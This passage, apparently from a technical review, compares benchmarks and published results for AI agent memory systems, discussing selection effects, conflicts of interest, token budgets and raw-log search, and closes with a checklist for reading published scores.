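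To check each task, the team ran GPT-5.6-Luna on it twice with the relevant messages and twice without them. They kept the task only if the model passed both runs with the messages and failed both without them.

The best agent, which combined GPT-5.6-Luna with the Hermes harness and Mem0, completed 70.67% of the 600 tasks. Luna had already completed every task when given the relevant messages, so most of the agent's failures probably came from not finding the information or not recognising that the task needed it.

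| Memory system in Hermes | GPT-5.6-Luna | MiniMax M3 | Total cost with Luna | Median seconds per task with Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in memory | 65.7% | 26.5% | $61 | 44 |
| Mem0 | 70.7% | 47.8% | $96 | 38 |
| Honcho | 68.5% | 47.3% | $143 | 45 |
| Hindsight | 69.5% | 41.0% | $85 | 55 |
| Supermemory | 59.2% | 20.0% | $346 | 53 |

Rathi and colleagues work at Mem0, so Mem0's first place needs independent confirmation. With Luna, Mem0's lead over Hindsight is seven tasks out of 600, which could easily be chance, especially with only three histories. In a separate test with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 5, Honcho came first with 35.8%, ahead of Mem0 with 32.3%.

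The choice of model mattered more than the choice among the leading memory systems. With Mem0, switching from Luna to MiniMax M3 lowered the score by 23 points. Mem0 improved on the built-in memory by five points with Luna but by 21 with MiniMax M3, so the measured value of a memory system depends on the model using it.

Part of the gap between models may come from how the tasks were selected. The team removed tasks that Luna failed with perfect memory, but didn't do the same for the other models. Some of the other models' failures could therefore be on tasks they would fail even with all the right messages. Giving each model those messages directly, in an oracle-evidence run, would show which failures these are.

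### Mem2ActBench and MemoryArena

*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 400 tasks in which an agent has to fill in a tool's settings from earlier conversations. In the main results, the agent is given the tool to use, so the scores don't measure whether it can choose the right one. The requests also contain phrases such as "book that flight", which are cues to look back at earlier conversations. DolphinBench deliberately avoids these cues.

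The best retrieval method gave an F1 of about 31 out of 100 for the settings, and supplying exactly the right memories raised it to 54. Perfect retrieval therefore adds 23 points but leaves the score 46 points short of 100, so the larger loss comes from how the agent uses the memories or from strict scoring of the settings. Shen and colleagues instead conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

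MemoryArena links subtasks across sessions, so a later one depends on what the agent learned or did earlier. It has 4,850 subtasks in areas such as travel planning, shopping for items that must fit together, and web research. Existing memory methods had low success rates, and a test that is too hard can't show which methods are better. When Huang and colleagues ran the travel tasks with Qwen3-8B, every method scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit. Stronger models could reveal differences between the methods, but *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) warns that published MemoryArena results use different models and protocols, so readers shouldn't combine them into one ranking.

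### MemDev-Bench and the harm that memory can do

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory on real code repositories. It pairs 555 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks based on real code changes, with 4,869 earlier tasks from the same repositories. Engineers checked whether each earlier task was strongly related, weakly related or unrelated to the later one. An agent works through the earlier tasks in order while the memory system builds its store, then attempts the later task.

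The experiments ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code on 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With unrestricted web access, the agent solved 93.3% of the tasks without memory, often because it found the published fix online. After the team blocked those sources, the agent solved 73.2%.

Chen and colleagues then selected the 133 tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three runs without memory. When the agent tried these tasks again, still without memory, it solved 35.3% of them. If the researchers had compared runs with memory against the original failures instead, they would have mistaken all of these chance successes for an effect of memory.

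Compared with the fresh runs, memory helped a little. The table averages five memory systems.

| History | 133 tasks the agent usually failed | 50 tasks the agent usually solved |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 35.3% | 94.0% |
| Related earlier tasks only | 39.9% | 94.9% |
| Related and unrelated tasks | 38.8% | 93.5% |

The 50 tasks are a sample of the 211 that the agent usually solved. If the sample is representative, memory built from the mixed history would raise the success rate over all 344 tasks by only about one percentage point. Memory made some failed tasks succeed and some solved tasks fail, so the net gain is smaller than the change in either direction. Among the 115 failures the team traced to memory, the most common mistake was applying an old solution to the wrong part of the code.

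When given the raw records of its earlier work instead, the agent took about a third fewer steps, but on the 133 harder tasks it used two and a half to five times as many input tokens.

theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports no benefit at all on coding tasks from letting agents search past sessions, provided they had other sources of context. The author's company had built a product around such transcripts, so the finding goes against its commercial interest. It is also consistent with the very small overall gain in MemDev-Bench.

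### Whether memory systems beat plain retrieval

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven memory systems with plain retrieval from the original text. It counts questions that only the memory system answers correctly as the system's *memory benefit*, and questions that only plain retrieval answers correctly as its *memory tax*. The system's net value is the benefit minus the tax.

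The study used three models and three benchmarks: LongMemEval-S; PersonaMem-v2, which tests preferences that users reveal indirectly; and MINT-Eval, which tests recall when similar facts interfere. In 99 comparisons, the memory systems scored higher than a single round of plain retrieval in 22 and tied in two. When plain retrieval searched twice, they scored higher in only nine, none of them on LongMemEval-S. Some gaps are too small to mean much, partly because GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 100 of LongMemEval's 500 questions.

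Returning the same number of items from each system would be unfair, because one system's items can be much longer than another's. He and colleagues therefore matched the share of its own store that each system showed the model. Equal shares can still contain very different numbers of tokens. If plain retrieval shows 5% of a 115,000-token history, the model gets 5,750 tokens, but if a system has condensed that history to 20,000 tokens, 5% is only 1,000. The team raised most systems' limits so that their shares roughly matched or exceeded that of plain retrieval, but comparing systems at equal numbers of tokens would be a better test.

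Other evidence suggests that the budget is only part of the explanation. Luo (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, found that in six of seven combinations of benchmark and model, plain retrieval with reranking beat every memory system compared, by 0.13 to 5.53 points. Even when models had access to everything in the memory stores, they answered less accurately than with the original evidence, so some of the information had been lost in rewriting.

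Keeping the original text can recover much of this loss. When He and colleagues let SimpleMem search the original history alongside its notes, its LongMemEval-S score rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above the 81.4% for two rounds of plain retrieval.

These results mostly concern chats. When the team tested memories of past tasks with a small model, condensed strategies beat raw records on some web tasks, but several memory methods did worse than raw records on tool use. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that none of the 12 memory systems it tested did best overall across 11 datasets. Reading the raw history still beat most of them on questions that depend on time. Zhiyu Li, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote MemOS, one of the systems tested.

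### Agents that search raw logs

Plain retrieval usually searches once or twice with the user's question, while an agent can search a complete log, read the results and decide what to look for next. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) claims that an agent using database queries and text search on its own log matches or beats specialised memory systems on all major memory benchmarks. Kumar writes for Hatchery, which has a product to sell.

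Researchers without a product have reported similar results. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, a model searches a plain-text log for exact words and patterns. It scored 95% to 97% on the ContextBench recall test, where methods that discarded or condensed the history scored at most 21%. On research sessions with several questions, it beat a summarising method by 8.8 points. The researchers designed the method and trained the model to use it, so the results don't show how well a model without that training would search.

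*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) compared eight memory systems with an agent that manages its own text files. The agent had the best average rank across five kinds of task. But it chose what to write in those files, so the result is better evidence for giving agents control over their memory than for keeping raw logs. In LongMemEval-V2, Codex also beat several retrieval methods by searching files, but it used a stronger model.

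Letta (2025), which makes an agent framework, warned against comparing frameworks with memory tools, because developers can combine them freely. Its leaderboard compares models by keeping the framework and tools fixed. Letta's later FrontierMemory test covers five agent harnesses, and according to the headline of ClawBeat's *Five AI agent harnesses took the same memory test* (2026), the results "weren't even close". A wide gap would support the raw-log claim only if the harnesses used the same model and differed mainly in how they handled memory.

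An agent's score on a raw log depends heavily on the model, which has to choose search terms, notice what is missing and decide when to stop. Kumar reports that scores rise with more capable models, so they partly measure the model's skill at searching. Memory systems' scores also depend on the model. He and colleagues found that replacing the answering model while keeping the store the same changed many memory systems' scores more than it changed the scores of plain retrieval.

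A fair test would give the same model either a memory system or the raw log, with equal limits on tokens and time, and repeat the comparison with a weaker model. If the raw log gives better results only with the stronger model, advice to developers should depend on which model they use. Current evidence makes raw-log search a necessary baseline for recall benchmarks, but it doesn't show that strong agents can work without memory systems.

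### A checklist for reading a published score

| Question to ask | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Which version of the benchmark and which questions did the test use? | Comparing scores on different questions, such as LoCoMo with and without its adversarial ones |
| How many pieces of evidence does a typical question need? | Taking recall of single facts as proof that a system can combine many events |
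| How well does the model do when it reads the whole history? | Crediting a memory system with accuracy that reading everything would match |
| How well does it do with no history? | Counting guesses, refusals and leaked answers as memory |
| How well does it do with exactly the evidence? | Blaming the memory system for tasks that the model can't do |
| How well does plain retrieval do with the same number of tokens? | Crediting a complex design with what ordinary search achieves |
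| Did every system use the same model and harness? | Ranking memory systems by the strength of the models behind them |
| Did the agent have to act, and did the request hint at the stored fact? | Assuming that an agent that can answer a question will know when to use the answer |
| Did the test include tasks that the agent already solves without memory? | Missing the harm that memory can do |
| Has anyone checked the answer key and tested the judge with wrong answers? | Treating faulty marks as real differences between systems |
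| How many separate histories and repeated runs support the score? | Mistaking chance for a lead |
| Does the cost include building the store, and how long does each answer take? | Choosing a system that is too expensive or too slow to use |
| Who ran the test, and did they tune the system on the same questions? | Expecting the same score on new histories |
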